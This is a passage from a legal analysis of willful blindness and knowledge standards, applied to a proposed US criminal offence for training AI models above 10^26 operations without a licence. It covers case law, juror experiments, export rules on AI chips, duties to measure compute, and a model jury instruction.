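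### Warnings since Jewell

Anthony Kennedy anticipated the doctrine's slide into recklessness and negligence in his dissent in Jewell, the Ninth Circuit's 1976 case about the car with the secret compartment. The trial judge had left out the high-probability requirement, and Kennedy argued that without it the jury instruction could cover an innocent wish to stay ignorant. He gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he has no reason to suspect drugs. A technician who asks to come off the mailing list for compute reports because they are dull is in much the same position.

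The judge had also left out the clause about actual contrary belief, so Kennedy feared that jurors might have convicted Jewell because "a reasonable man should have inspected the car", which is a test of negligence. He also objected that the instruction allowed a conviction even if Jewell was "not actually aware" of the marijuana. Kennedy thought that true ignorance, however unreasonable, could not satisfy a statute that requires knowledge. He would have presented awareness of a high probability as a definition of knowledge, not as an alternative to it.

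His remedy depends entirely on the belief element. It would cover the chief executive in the table, who never asked, but not the engineer or the team. Kennedy expressly distinguished awareness of a high probability from "a suspicion followed by a failure to make further inquiry".

The law professor Ira Robbins developed the criticism in a 1990 article, The Ostrich Instruction. O'Toole cites him on the risk that jurors will convict people for negligence, and for his observation that some appeals courts had increased that risk. Robbins also objected to the doctrine in its proper form. According to *Decoding Guilty Minds*, he thought that proving someone decided not to find out was not enough to justify punishing them under a statute requiring knowledge. He accepted punishing people for recklessness and recommended that legislatures sometimes substitute it for the knowledge requirement, but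 he objected to courts making that change themselves.

Global-Tech should have reassured critics like Robbins, since the Supreme Court rejected a test based on "a known risk" and "deliberate indifference". But *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment*, a commentary by the law firm Foley, questions whether that test differs from the Court's own. It asks how awareness of a known risk differs from belief in a high probability, and what "deliberate" means if deliberate indifference involves no active effort. It also notes that Pentalpha would have lost under the Federal Circuit's test, the Supreme Court's, and probably Kennedy's requirement of actual knowledge.

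The engineer's one-in-three chance answers the first question, and the answer to the second is that people can deliberately choose not to care. The commentary does show that the facts of Global-Tech, the Supreme Court's leading case, don't help explain the difference between recklessness and willful blindness, because the company's conduct was bad enough to fail every version of the test. Trial judges therefore can't use the case as an example of a defendant who was reckless but not willfully blind.

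### Two defendants who said they were convicted of carelessness

Frederic Bourke, a founder of the handbag company Dooney & Bourke, invested about $8 million in a scheme to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company when the government privatised it. The organiser, Viktor Kozeny, was bribing Azerbaijani officials. In 2009 a New York jury convicted Bourke of conspiring to violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main American law against bribing foreign officials, and of lying to the FBI. On appeal, in United States v. Kozeny (2011), he argued that the conscious-avoidance instruction had let jurors convict him for checking too little before he invested.

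The Second Circuit disagreed. Bourke knew that corruption was widespread in Azerbaijan and knew Kozeny's reputation as the "Pirate of Prague". He had asked on a recorded telephone call what he and his fellow investors should do if someone told them about a bribe. He had also helped set up separate American companies to shield investors from liability. The judges thought this was ample evidence that he suspected bribery and had tried not to learn about it. They added that the trial judge had told jurors not to convict him for negligence, and they saw no reason to think the jurors had ignored her.

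After the trial, the jury foreman told reporters that the jurors thought Bourke knew, and that he definitely could have known, because knowing is an investor's job. The second claim is a finding of negligence, not knowledge. This is only one juror's summary, and it may have been a careless way of saying that the evidence was strong. Even if it was accurate, federal evidence rules generally stop courts from using jurors' statements about their deliberations to overturn a verdict. Appeals courts presume that jurors followed the instruction and can rarely find out whether they did.

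Judge Kelly answered a similar complaint for the Eighth Circuit in *United States v. McHarding Degan Galimah* (2014). Galimah, a Liberian immigrant in Minnesota, bought twelve handguns from a licensed dealer, whose paperwork warned that exporting them might require a licence. He shipped them to Liberia at the bottom of barrels of household goods. He listed the other goods in considerable detail on the customs forms but left out the guns.

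The trial judge held that prosecutors had to prove Galimah knew the exports were illegal, but told jurors they could infer that knowledge if he had "deliberately closed his eyes" to whether they were. Galimah said this instruction implied that he had a duty to learn the law and allowed a conviction for what he "should have known".

Kelly replied that the instruction left the government's burden unchanged. She reasoned that a person who knows enough about the law to avoid learning the definite truth must at least be aware of a high probability that he is breaking it. The dealer's warning and the hidden guns supported that inference. She also relied on a Tenth Circuit case about an exporter who said he had not "extensively" studied a government document on the ban on trade with Libya. The court had treated his failure to study the document as evidence that he was avoiding its contents.

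Kelly's answer is convincing about Galimah, who hid the guns, but less convincing about the jury instruction. The jurors heard that negligence, carelessness and mistake were not enough, but the instruction did not mention a high probability. A juror who thought Galimah had noticed some risk of illegality and disregarded it could have called that closing his eyes and voted to convict.

She infers belief from avoidance, which is also unsafe in a compute case because a manager who refuses to hear the total may think the run will probably stay under the threshold.

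### Whether ordinary people can tell knowledge from recklessness

*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested the assumption that jurors can apply these categories. The study used 150 very short stories about a man called John who causes some kind of harm. In one plot, he drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each of the 30 plots had five versions, and a single sentence showed whether John had acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without blame.

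In the most relevant experiment, 201 people each read 30 stories and chose the legal definition that best matched John's state of mind. They had the definitions in front of them throughout.

| John's state of mind | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

Guessing would have produced about 20%, so people weren't just guessing. But they punished knowing and reckless conduct similarly. When 196 people rated how much punishment John deserved, without seeing the definitions, their ratings for the two states differed significantly in only six of the 30 plots. In one of those six, they punished the reckless version more. Other groups who saw the definitions distinguished the two states no better.

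Nine criminal law professors sorted the stories with 84% accuracy, which suggests the stories were reasonably clear. But one phrase Shen and colleagues used to signal recklessness was that John "realizes it is very likely" that the harm might occur. A person who thinks a fact very likely comes close to satisfying the belief element of willful blindness, so some of these mistakes may reflect a real overlap between the categories.

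The stories also dealt with John's knowledge of the results of his actions, not of existing facts. A compute total is mostly an existing fact about a training run, although it is also a result of the run.

*Decoding Guilty Minds* reports six later experiments on existing facts, with participants recruited online in 2015 and 2016. The experiments used nine offences, such as driving drugs across a border and selling alcohol to someone underage. Participants identified clear knowledge 81% of the time. When the evidence showed only that the character, John, had good reason to be suspicious, 40% called him reckless, 28% called him knowing and 30% called him negligent.

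The results were more worrying when people had to decide whether John was guilty. In one experiment, the statute mentioned no mental state, and 82% of people convicted him if the story said he thought there was "a good chance" of the fact, or that it was "quite possible". The researchers then gave another group a statute with "knowingly" in bold and a definition underneath, and 81% still convicted. At that rate, an average jury of twelve would begin discussion with about ten votes to convict a reckless defendant of a knowing offence.

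The last experiment examined why. People who had to apply a knowledge requirement classified John as knowing in 33% of these reckless stories, compared with 18% when they only had to pick a category. So the requirement seems to have changed how some people classified him, when it should have changed their verdicts. If people in this experiment convicted as often as those in the previous one, nearly half of them convicted John even though they had classified him as less than knowing.

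There are two reasons not to apply the 81% directly to real trials. The researchers gave no instruction on the burden of proof and expected that including one would have noticeably changed the results. Their general instruction may also have misled participants by stating that a crime requires a "culpable mental state", which "means either knowingly, recklessly or negligently". Someone reading quickly could conclude that any of the three was enough, whatever the statute required.

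Mott and Solomon (2026), in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, found that a different instruction did make people less likely to find knowledge. Their participants, recruited in 2017, read about a car thief who flees from the police, drives the wrong way down a highway and kills another driver. All of them learned that the thief was guilty only if he caused the death knowingly. In one study of 198 people, 58% said he had. When the instructions also defined recklessness, made clear that it was not enough for guilt, and let people answer a separate question about it, the figure fell to 34%.

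That drop could have happened because people were content to call Joseph reckless once they had the option. So Mott and Solomon ran another study, with 243 people, in which some heard about recklessness but could answer only the question about knowledge. Those people were still less likely to find knowledge (44%, compared with 57% of the others). On a jury of twelve, that would mean about five initial votes for guilt instead of about seven. Legal definitions seem to have contributed little, since the results of a study of 317 people were almost the same with and without them.

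Two differences help reconcile the two sets of experiments. Mott and Solomon told participants outright that a merely reckless driver was not guilty, whereas participants in *Decoding Guilty Minds* had to infer this from one word in the statute. The stories also differ. Joseph had reason to fear a crash but could hardly have thought one practically certain, and nobody would describe him as avoiding a fact.

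No study in either set used a technical quantity or a willful-blindness instruction, so the implications for a FLOP count are partly guesswork. The nearest offences are selling alcohol to a minor and tattooing one, because they also depend on a number, the customer's age, that the defendant could easily have checked. If jurors see the engineer as similar to a bartender who didn't ask for identification, the experiments suggest that most will convict for recklessness, whatever mental state the statute requires.

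A bartender can look at a customer's face, but nobody can look at a cluster and see 10^26 operations, so jurors will depend on experts to tell them how likely that total seemed at the time. This could help the defence, because an expert can be more precise than a witness describing a teenager's appearance. If the expert says that the finance director's information implied a 52% chance, jurors may decide that this falls short of a "high probability".

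Hindsight would work against the defence. Every story in *Decoding Guilty Minds* revealed that the fact in question was true, and the researchers warn that this makes it hard to judge how probable the fact looked beforehand. Jurors in a compute trial would face the same problem, because the government must prove that the total was 1.03 × 10^26. Once they accept that utilisation was 40%, an engineer who allowed for 35% may seem to have been deceiving himself.

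### How well the safeguards work

The doctrine seems less likely to slide into negligence than into recklessness. In *Decoding Guilty Minds*, fewer than half of the participants convicted John when the possibility had never occurred to him. Judges also usually instruct jurors that carelessness is not enough for willful blindness, which matches most people's intuitions. But most people are inclined to convict for recklessness, and judges typically don't tell jurors whether it is enough. The engineer who saw a one-in-three chance of crossing the threshold is therefore in more danger of conviction than the team that never thought about it.

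The belief element would protect the engineer if jurors applied it strictly, and courts have given it more support since 2011. O'Toole notes that virtually no court had contrasted willful blindness with recklessness before Global-Tech. Simons cites decisions from the Third and Fourth Circuits that now draw that contrast. He adds that courts that tell jurors recklessness is insufficient typically don't define it, and the word may not mean much to a juror without a definition.

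The criminal burden of proof helps a defendant when the evidence leaves doubt about what he believed, but not when jurors misunderstand what prosecutors have to prove. Jurors who think that knowing of a risk is enough for guilt can be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the engineer knew of one, especially if he said so in writing.

### Germany, England and Canada

German criminal law treats some conscious risk-taking as intent, so courts would not need to stretch the meaning of knowledge to hold the engineer liable. Under the doctrine of *dolus eventualis*, or conditional intent, people act intentionally if they recognise that something is possible and accept it for the sake of their goal. If they recognise the possibility but seriously trust that it won't happen, they are only negligent, and negligence is a crime only where a statute says so. The engineer would have acted intentionally if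 he thought "if we cross the threshold, so be it", but not if he was confident of finishing under it. The probability of crossing the threshold is evidence of his attitude, but no fixed percentage establishes intent.

The distinction is hard to apply. After two men raced through central Berlin in 2016 and killed another driver, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned both murder convictions in 2018. In 2020, after a retrial, it upheld a murder conviction for the driver who had hit the victim's car. German legislators can exclude conditional intent by requiring that the offender act *wissentlich*, with certain knowledge, and could use this standard term to spare the engineer.

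In Glanville Williams's statement of the English rule, which the majority in Jewell quoted, willful blindness applies to someone whose suspicion has been aroused and who "deliberately omits to make further enquiries" because he wishes to remain in ignorance. The rule is wider than the American one in that it requires neither a high probability nor an active step, but narrower in that it requires the wish to remain ignorant. It would not cover the engineer who skipped the check because the launch date was close, though it would probably cover the finance director who declined the running total so as not to know it.

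English judges have also guarded against the slide into negligence. In Roper v. Taylor's Central Garages (1951), Mr Justice Devlin distinguished people who deliberately avoid making inquiries because they don't want the answer from people who merely neglect to make inquiries that a reasonable person would make. He thought ignorance from mere neglect generally had no place in the criminal law.

The Supreme Court of Canada similarly distinguished willful blindness from recklessness in Sansregret v. The Queen (1985). A reckless person sees a danger and carries on, while a willfully blind person sees the need to ask but chooses not to because he doesn't want to know the truth. In R. v. Briscoe (2010), the court added that willful blindness is better described as deliberate ignorance because it involves more than a failure to inquire. Simons reports that the Canadian scholar Christopher Sherrin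 has nevertheless called for courts to use recklessness instead, as Robbins did in the United States.

An American legislature could do this openly by making it an offence to exceed the compute threshold recklessly. Simons sees some merit in that approach if the sentence is lower than for a knowing violation, and suggests that some crimes could have a separate grade for each mental state. The engineer who saw a one-in-three chance would then face the lesser charge, and jurors would have to decide whether the risk was unjustifiable and whether taking it was a gross deviation from lawful behaviour.

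Those limits would matter a great deal for runs near the threshold. A firm that plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations always knows it might pass 10^26. If knowing of any chance were enough, the firm could be guilty whenever a run used 12% more operations than the firm had honestly forecast.

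## Drafting the offence, the duty to measure and the jury instruction

If recklessness is too broad for firms close to the compute threshold, Congress can keep knowledge as the required mental state and deal separately with developers that never measure their compute. It could write "knowingly" and leave willful blindness to the courts. It could also define knowledge in the statute, make failure to measure a separate violation, or let missing records help prove knowledge. These approaches lead to different verdicts for the people in the example run, and a statute can combine several.

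### Leaving "knowingly" to the courts

The simplest offence might read:

> A person commits an offence if they train a model without a licence, knowing that its training compute exceeds or will exceed 10^26 operations.

Because "knowing" comes directly before the number, a court would find it hard to treat the threshold like the weight of a drug shipment. The words "or will exceed" are needed because the example run doesn't cross the threshold until day 74. Without them, a head of training who planned the whole run and resigned on day 70 could say there had been nothing to know.

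"Willfully" would be a riskier word. In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), a gambler who owed a Reno casino $160,000 bought cashier's cheques for just under $10,000 each so that banks wouldn't report the cash. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the statute punished only "willful" violations, which meant he had to know that splitting up the cash was itself illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

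Under the simple wording, the outcome for the chief executive who heard that the chance was 90% and turned down a free running total depends on the court. A San Francisco jury could probably convict him, while a judge in Chicago might not let jurors consider willful blindness at all. This approach costs small developers nothing, but it gives poor notice, because an executive could read the whole statute without learning that refusing to hear a number may count as knowing it.

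### Writing "high probability" into the statute

Congress added a definition of knowledge to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1988. The original 1977 Act covered companies that paid an agent while "knowing or having reason to know" that the agent would pass the money on as a bribe. Businesses complained that "reason to know" punished negligence. The 1988 amendment deleted those words and said that a person knows of a circumstance if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not. The committee that settled the text wanted to reach executives who deliberately avoided learning the facts, but not people guilty only of "mere foolishness".

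This is almost exactly the Model Penal Code's test, which does not require deliberate avoidance. The judge who tried Frederic Bourke, the founder of a handbag company who invested in the Azerbaijani scheme, nevertheless told jurors to look for deliberate avoidance as well.

Export regulations have used "high probability" in their definition of knowledge since 1996, according to NYU's compliance and enforcement blog. Under that definition, awareness "is inferred" from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts, with no exception for someone who actually believed the opposite. The definition also counts "reason to know" as a form of knowledge, a phrase Congress removed from the bribery law for being too broad.

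The words "is inferred" are a problem in a criminal trial because they sound like an order to the jury. In a different regulation, on recovering semiconductor subsidies, the Commerce Department wrote instead that awareness "can be inferred" from the same kinds of evidence (eCFR, *Knowingly*). A drafter should copy that wording.

The Commerce Department's abandoned 2004 proposal, published in the Federal Register, would have loosened the export definition of knowledge further. It deleted "known to a person" from the phrase about disregarding facts, because a definition of knowledge shouldn't use the word "known". But those words make clear that the person must have had the facts. Without them, an official could more easily accuse a company of disregarding something it had never learned.

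A definition for training compute could read:

> A person knows that training compute exceeds 10^26 operations if they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless they actually believe that it does not. "High probability" means much more likely than not. Deliberately avoiding a measurement may be evidence of that awareness.

Under this definition, the chief executive who was told the chance was 90%, and believed it, would be guilty whether he refused the total or never thought to ask for it. The finance director who put the chance at 52% and the engineer who put it at one in three would not be guilty. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove a deliberate step, but they would still need evidence of what one person believed.

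Congress might think that too severe for a crime with a long sentence. Individuals face at most five years in prison for each bribery violation under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. If the maximum for unlicensed training were 20 years, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, the case for adding the avoidance element to the definition would be strong.

The statute should also specify when a company knows something. Export Law Blog, discussing charges against Amplifier Research, points out that the export definition doesn't address this, or whether every employee's knowledge counts as the employer's. A compute statute could provide that a company knows the total only if at least one person responsible for the run knows it. Prosecutors then couldn't prove a company's knowledge by combining what three employees knew if each had only one of the numbers.

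### The Commerce Department's rules on AI chips

The Commerce Department has already applied the export definition to model training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) warned that a seller of AI chips may need a licence if, for example, it knows that a foreign cloud provider will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in China, and that the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered companies that transfer chips they already have and Americans who provide services or other support. It told exporters not to "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence.

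Lawyers expected the agency to find knowledge fairly readily. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, wrote that the statement put cloud providers on notice about Chinese customers and might let the agency "impute" knowledge to them in some cases. Morrison Foerster, another firm, advised in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that ignoring a red flag could be enough for an enforcement action. A standard that imputes knowledge to a company because it received a general warning is much looser than the Global-Tech test. It is easier to justify in civil enforcement than in a criminal trial, where export law requires a willful violation and allows up to 20 years in prison.

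The Bureau of Industry and Security has since issued firmer rules. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, clarified that chips for companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries need a licence even if the buyer is elsewhere. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and extended licensing to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to those companies. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 framework that the government never enforced. The new rule's summary doesn't mention the 2025 policy statement, so the warning about weapons and military intelligence probably still applies.

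The new control is the closest thing in American law to the example offence because it depends on a seller's knowledge of a quantity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to a data centre supplying those customers with "total processing performance" above 12 million. Export officials calculate this performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. The cluster in the example run has more than fifty times the limit.

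A limit on capacity is much easier to apply than a limit on operations, because a seller can calculate capacity from an order form and a specification sheet without estimating utilisation. The rule makes splitting capacity between data centres less useful, since officials add together those that are networked to work as one. It also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", so a company that avoids asking questions may breach that duty even if nobody can prove what it knew.

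Fair notice has been a weakness of the export rules on cloud computing. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that selling computing power over the cloud was not subject to those rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster describes some of the new rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments as contestable. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a company acted willfully if it had relied on BIS's advice. Congress could avoid the same dispute by applying a compute offence only to training runs that begin after the government publishes its rules for counting compute.

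### Making failure to measure the violation

A duty to measure would let the government act against a developer that didn't count its training compute, without having to prove that anyone suspected the total was over the threshold. Such a duty could follow the European Commission's guidelines, under which providers should estimate their training compute before the large pre-training run begins and notify the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold. If it doesn't, they should "closely monitor" their actual and expected compute throughout training and for the rest of the model's life.

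A provider's notice should give its estimate to two significant figures and describe the method. Two significant figures would be too imprecise for an American offence, because the example run's 1.03 × 10^26 and a lawful run's 9.96 × 10^25 would both round to 1.0 × 10^26.

The Commission also interprets the AI Act's phrase "becomes known" broadly and may require notice as soon as a provider "can reasonably foresee" that its model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. This standard is close to negligence, which is acceptable for an administrative fine but would be a bad model for defining a serious crime.

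The European Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider therefore doesn't break the law merely by skipping the estimate. But if its model meets the threshold and it fails to give notice, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The Act itself requires providers to record the computing resources used for training, among other technical details, but only for models placed on the EU market. The duty wouldn't apply to a firm that trained a model and kept it for internal use.

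American pollution law goes further, and section 113(c)(2) of the Clean Air Act makes it a crime to knowingly tamper with a required monitoring device or method, make it inaccurate, or fail to install it. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with five for knowingly breaking the main emission rules. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a plant emitted too much. In 2016 the owner and the manager of a power plant in Agawam, Massachusetts, agreed to plead guilty over tampering with its emissions monitor and submitting false reports.

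The Clean Air Act offence covers only monitoring that the law already requires, so Congress would have to create the duty before it could punish a breach. For training compute, it might write:

> (a) A person who plans a training run on chips that could perform more than 10^25 operations at full speed must estimate its training compute in writing before the run begins, record operations daily during the run, and keep both records for five years.
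>
> (b) Knowingly failing to make or keep these records, or tampering with them, is punishable by up to two years in prison.
>
> (c) Any other failure is subject to a civil penalty of up to 5% of the cost of the run.

In this draft, the duty to measure depends on a developer's computing capacity. If it applied only to runs that used more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have to measure a run's compute to learn whether the duty applied, and one that never measured could claim not to know that it did. A developer can calculate its capacity before the run starts, provided the statute specifies which number format to use for peak speed.

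The example run had a capacity of 2.56 × 10^26 operations, about 25 times the trigger, so the firm breached the duty on the first day by starting without an estimate. Prosecutors could prove this with an invoice and a specification sheet, without proving the run's utilisation. The chief executive would be guilty of the two-year offence if he was responsible for the records, knew the size of the cluster and knew that nobody was keeping a log. If the team never thought about the matter, the only penalty would be a civil one against the firm, of up to $7.2 million at the price assumed earlier.

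Most small developers would have no duty to measure. At the H100's 16-bit speed, 10^25 operations of capacity is about 117,000 chip-days, or 1,300 chips for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs around $5.6 million, and a developer spending less on the same chips would be exempt. For a developer just over the threshold, a $1,000 counter would add about 0.02% to that cost. The written estimate and five years of storage would cost more than the counter, but still very little compared with the run. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. A duty that begins at 10^25 operations of capacity would cover many more developers than that, though keeping a log is far less burdensome than applying for a licence.

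The penalty for not measuring also has to be large enough to deter developers. A fixed fine of $1 million would be 0.7% of the cost of the example run, and a developer expecting legal trouble over its total compute might willingly pay it. Some executives would even risk a two-year maximum sentence for not measuring to avoid creating evidence for a charge that carries 20 years, so a duty to measure doesn't make willful blindness redundant. Congress could reduce the temptation by letting the regulator halt any run that has no log.

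The U.S. Supreme Court has limited when failing to act can be a crime. In Lambert v. California (1957), it overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles woman who hadn't registered with the police as a convicted felon, because nothing suggested she knew about the duty to register or probably should have. A large AI company with a legal department couldn't argue that it was similarly unaware of a duty to measure its training compute, but a start-up renting chips for the first time might. Congress could require cloud providers to notify every customer whose booking passes the trigger of that duty.

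An individual might also object that the duty forces people to record evidence against themselves. Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, so the objection mainly matters for people who train models in their own name. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to require records from lawful businesses, but in 1968 it let gamblers refuse to register for a tax aimed at people who were almost certainly committing crimes. A duty that starts at 10^25 operations of capacity would apply mostly to lawful runs, so it would be much less vulnerable to this objection than one limited to unlicensed runs above 10^26.

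The 2004 export proposal would also have given exporters a safe harbour from enforcement if they checked for warning signs, resolved them and reported them before shipping, unless they actually knew something was wrong. The agency expected to answer most reports within 45 days. A compute regulator could offer similar protection to a developer that submitted its estimate and method in advance, but leaving chips idle for 45 days would cost the example firm $86 million. To avoid that delay, the firm would have to apply during the design stage, when its estimate would still be rough, so the regulator should approve the method first and accept updated figures later.

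Training methods change so quickly that Erben and colleagues admit they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Congress should therefore leave the counting method to regulations, and provide that the rules in force when a training run begins apply until it ends.

### Presuming knowledge from missing records

In a criminal trial, American courts would almost certainly refuse to enforce a statutory provision that a developer without records "is presumed to have known" that its training compute was over the threshold. The Constitution requires the government to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and this presumption would relieve it of proving knowledge.

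The presumption would be unconstitutional even if the developer could rebut it. In Francis v. Franklin (1985), an escaping prisoner shot a man through a front door and claimed that the gun had gone off by accident. The judge told jurors that the law presumes people intend their acts, but that the presumption may be rebutted. The Supreme Court held that this instruction unconstitutionally shifted the burden of proof on intent. The EU can presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities and require the provider to show otherwise, because a provider that fails faces regulation rather than a criminal conviction.

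Congress could instead allow jurors to infer knowledge without requiring them to:

> If the defendant was required to keep records of training compute and did not, the jury may, but need not, consider this together with the other evidence in deciding whether the defendant knew that the total exceeded 10^26 operations.

The Supreme Court accepts this kind of inference if it is reasonable on the facts of the case. In County Court of Ulster County v. Allen (1979), it upheld a New York rule that let jurors infer that everyone in a car possessed two large handguns sticking out of a teenage passenger's handbag. But the inferred fact must be more likely than not to follow from the proven one. In 1969 the Court rejected a presumption that anyone possessing marijuana knew it had been imported, because Americans also grew it. A year later it allowed a similar presumption for heroin, because almost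 none was made in the United States, but rejected one for cocaine.

Applying the same test to training compute means asking whether people at firms without records usually know that their runs are over the threshold. Nobody has evidence on this. The inference would be absurd for a firm running 8,000 chips for 75 days, since the run couldn't reach 10^26 operations. It would be reasonable for a firm with 200,000 chips, but prosecutors could already prove nearly as much from the chip order. An inference from missing records would help prosecutors most in a close case like the example run, where it is least reliable. Jurors could use it to convict the engineer who saw a one-in-three chance of crossing the threshold, or the team that never thought about the threshold.

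It would also not prove the total itself. Regulators can handle that gap better outside criminal law. When a power plant's emissions monitor fails, federal rules make the operator fill in the missing hours with substitute figures, which get less favourable to the operator as the monitor's record gets worse. A compute regulator could similarly assume 60% utilisation on unrecorded days. The example run would then have an official total of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, enough to require a licence or justify a civil penalty. This would give developers a good reason to keep records without sending anyone to prison based on an assumed number.

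Congress could also drop knowledge from the compute offence and let developers avoid conviction by proving that they honestly and reasonably believed they were under the threshold. This would probably be constitutional. In Patterson v. New York (1977), the Supreme Court let New York make murder defendants prove that they had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, because that was a separate defence and not an element of murder. The change would make prosecution much easier. However, a firm that had kept no records would struggle to prove such a belief, so the law could send its managers to prison for what amounted to negligence.

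### Verdicts under each approach

The table assumes that jurors accept the evidence about each person's belief and that the government can prove the total where it needs to.

| Person in the example run | "Knowingly" alone | "High probability" definition | Duty to measure | Optional inference from missing records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive told 90%, who turned down a free total | Probably guilty in San Francisco, uncertain in Chicago | Guilty | Guilty of the lesser offence if responsible for the records | More likely to be convicted than under "knowingly" alone |
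| Chief executive told 90%, who never thought of asking | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty of the lesser offence if responsible and aware that there was no log | At risk of conviction |
| Engineer who saw a one-in-three chance | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty of the lesser offence if responsible and aware that there was no log | Should be acquitted, but at some risk |
| Team that never thought about the threshold | Not guilty | Not guilty | Firm pays a civil penalty | Should be acquitted, but at some risk |

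A breach of a duty to measure is easier to prove than a violation under the other approaches, and the duty is reasonably fair if it comes with a capacity trigger and a notice to customers. It costs developers slightly more than the other approaches. Congress should combine it with a statutory definition of knowledge for the licensing offence, so that executives can read what they must not do. Congress should leave out an inference from missing records, because it adds little to that combination except a risk of convicting careless people.

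### A jury instruction for compute cases

A judge will have to explain whatever statute Congress writes to jurors who have probably never heard of a floating-point operation. The instruction below assumes that the statute requires knowledge and leaves willful blindness to the courts. It is meant to follow Global-Tech more closely than most existing instructions do. Under the Ninth Circuit's commentary, a judge could add wording like this or refuse a defendant's request to add it.

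> The government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew that this training run used, or would use, more than 10^26 operations. Knowing that the run was very large is not enough. If you are not convinced that the defendant was actually aware of this fact, you may still find knowledge, but only if the government has proved beyond reasonable doubt that (1) during the run, the defendant personally believed it was highly probable that the total had passed, or would pass, 10^26 operations, and (2) the defendant then took a deliberate step to avoid confirming that belief. "Highly probable" means much more likely than not. [The government says that the step was ordering staff to stop recording operations.] Neither the lack of a measurement nor a failure to think of asking for one is a deliberate step. A defendant who honestly believed that the total would stay at or below 10^26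 operations did not have knowledge, even if that belief was mistaken or unreasonable. Neither carelessness nor recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it without good reason, is knowledge. You should consider what the defendant knew and believed at the time, not what experts calculated later.

Under this instruction, jurors could convict the manager who saw 9.6 × 10^25 on the counter on day 70 and then switched the counter off. They should acquit the finance director who thought the odds were 52% and the engineer who honestly expected 32% utilisation. The executive who turned down a free total is a harder case. If the judge regards that refusal as a deliberate step, as *Yi* suggests a San Francisco judge could, the judge would name it in the brackets. Otherwise, the judge should leave willful blindness out of the instruction and let jurors decide only whether the executive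 actually knew.

Prosecutors would probably object to the definition of "highly probable", but without it each juror would privately choose a standard, and some might settle for a bare possibility. A percentage would be clearer still, but it would encourage jurors to treat a witness's vague memory as a measurement.

The sentence on recklessness is also unusual, but it is worth including because a similar warning made Mott and Solomon's participants less likely to find knowledge.

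Small changes could make the instruction unsafe:

- Replacing "highly probable" with "a risk" or "a real possibility" would let jurors convict the engineer who saw a one-in-three chance.
- If the judge mentions what "a reasonable developer" would have realised, jurors may convict the team that never thought about the threshold.
- Phrases such as "closed his eyes" or "buried his head in the sand" are vivid, but jurors could apply them to anyone who didn't check.
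- A judge who tells jurors that the law presumes knowledge from missing logs has probably given the defendant a successful appeal. The same goes for telling them that breaking a duty to measure is itself proof of knowledge. The breach may be evidence of avoidance, but it doesn't show what anyone believed about the total.
- In a trial of one executive, "the company knew" invites jurors to add together facts that different employees held. The instruction should refer to the defendant by name.
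- If another instruction in the same trial allows jurors to infer intent from "reckless indifference", as happened in the *Surgery Center Management* fraud case, it will contradict the sentence excluding recklessness. The judge has to remove it or confine it to the charge it belongs to.
- Leaving out "during the run" would expose an accountant who worked out the total from the final invoices a month after training had finished.
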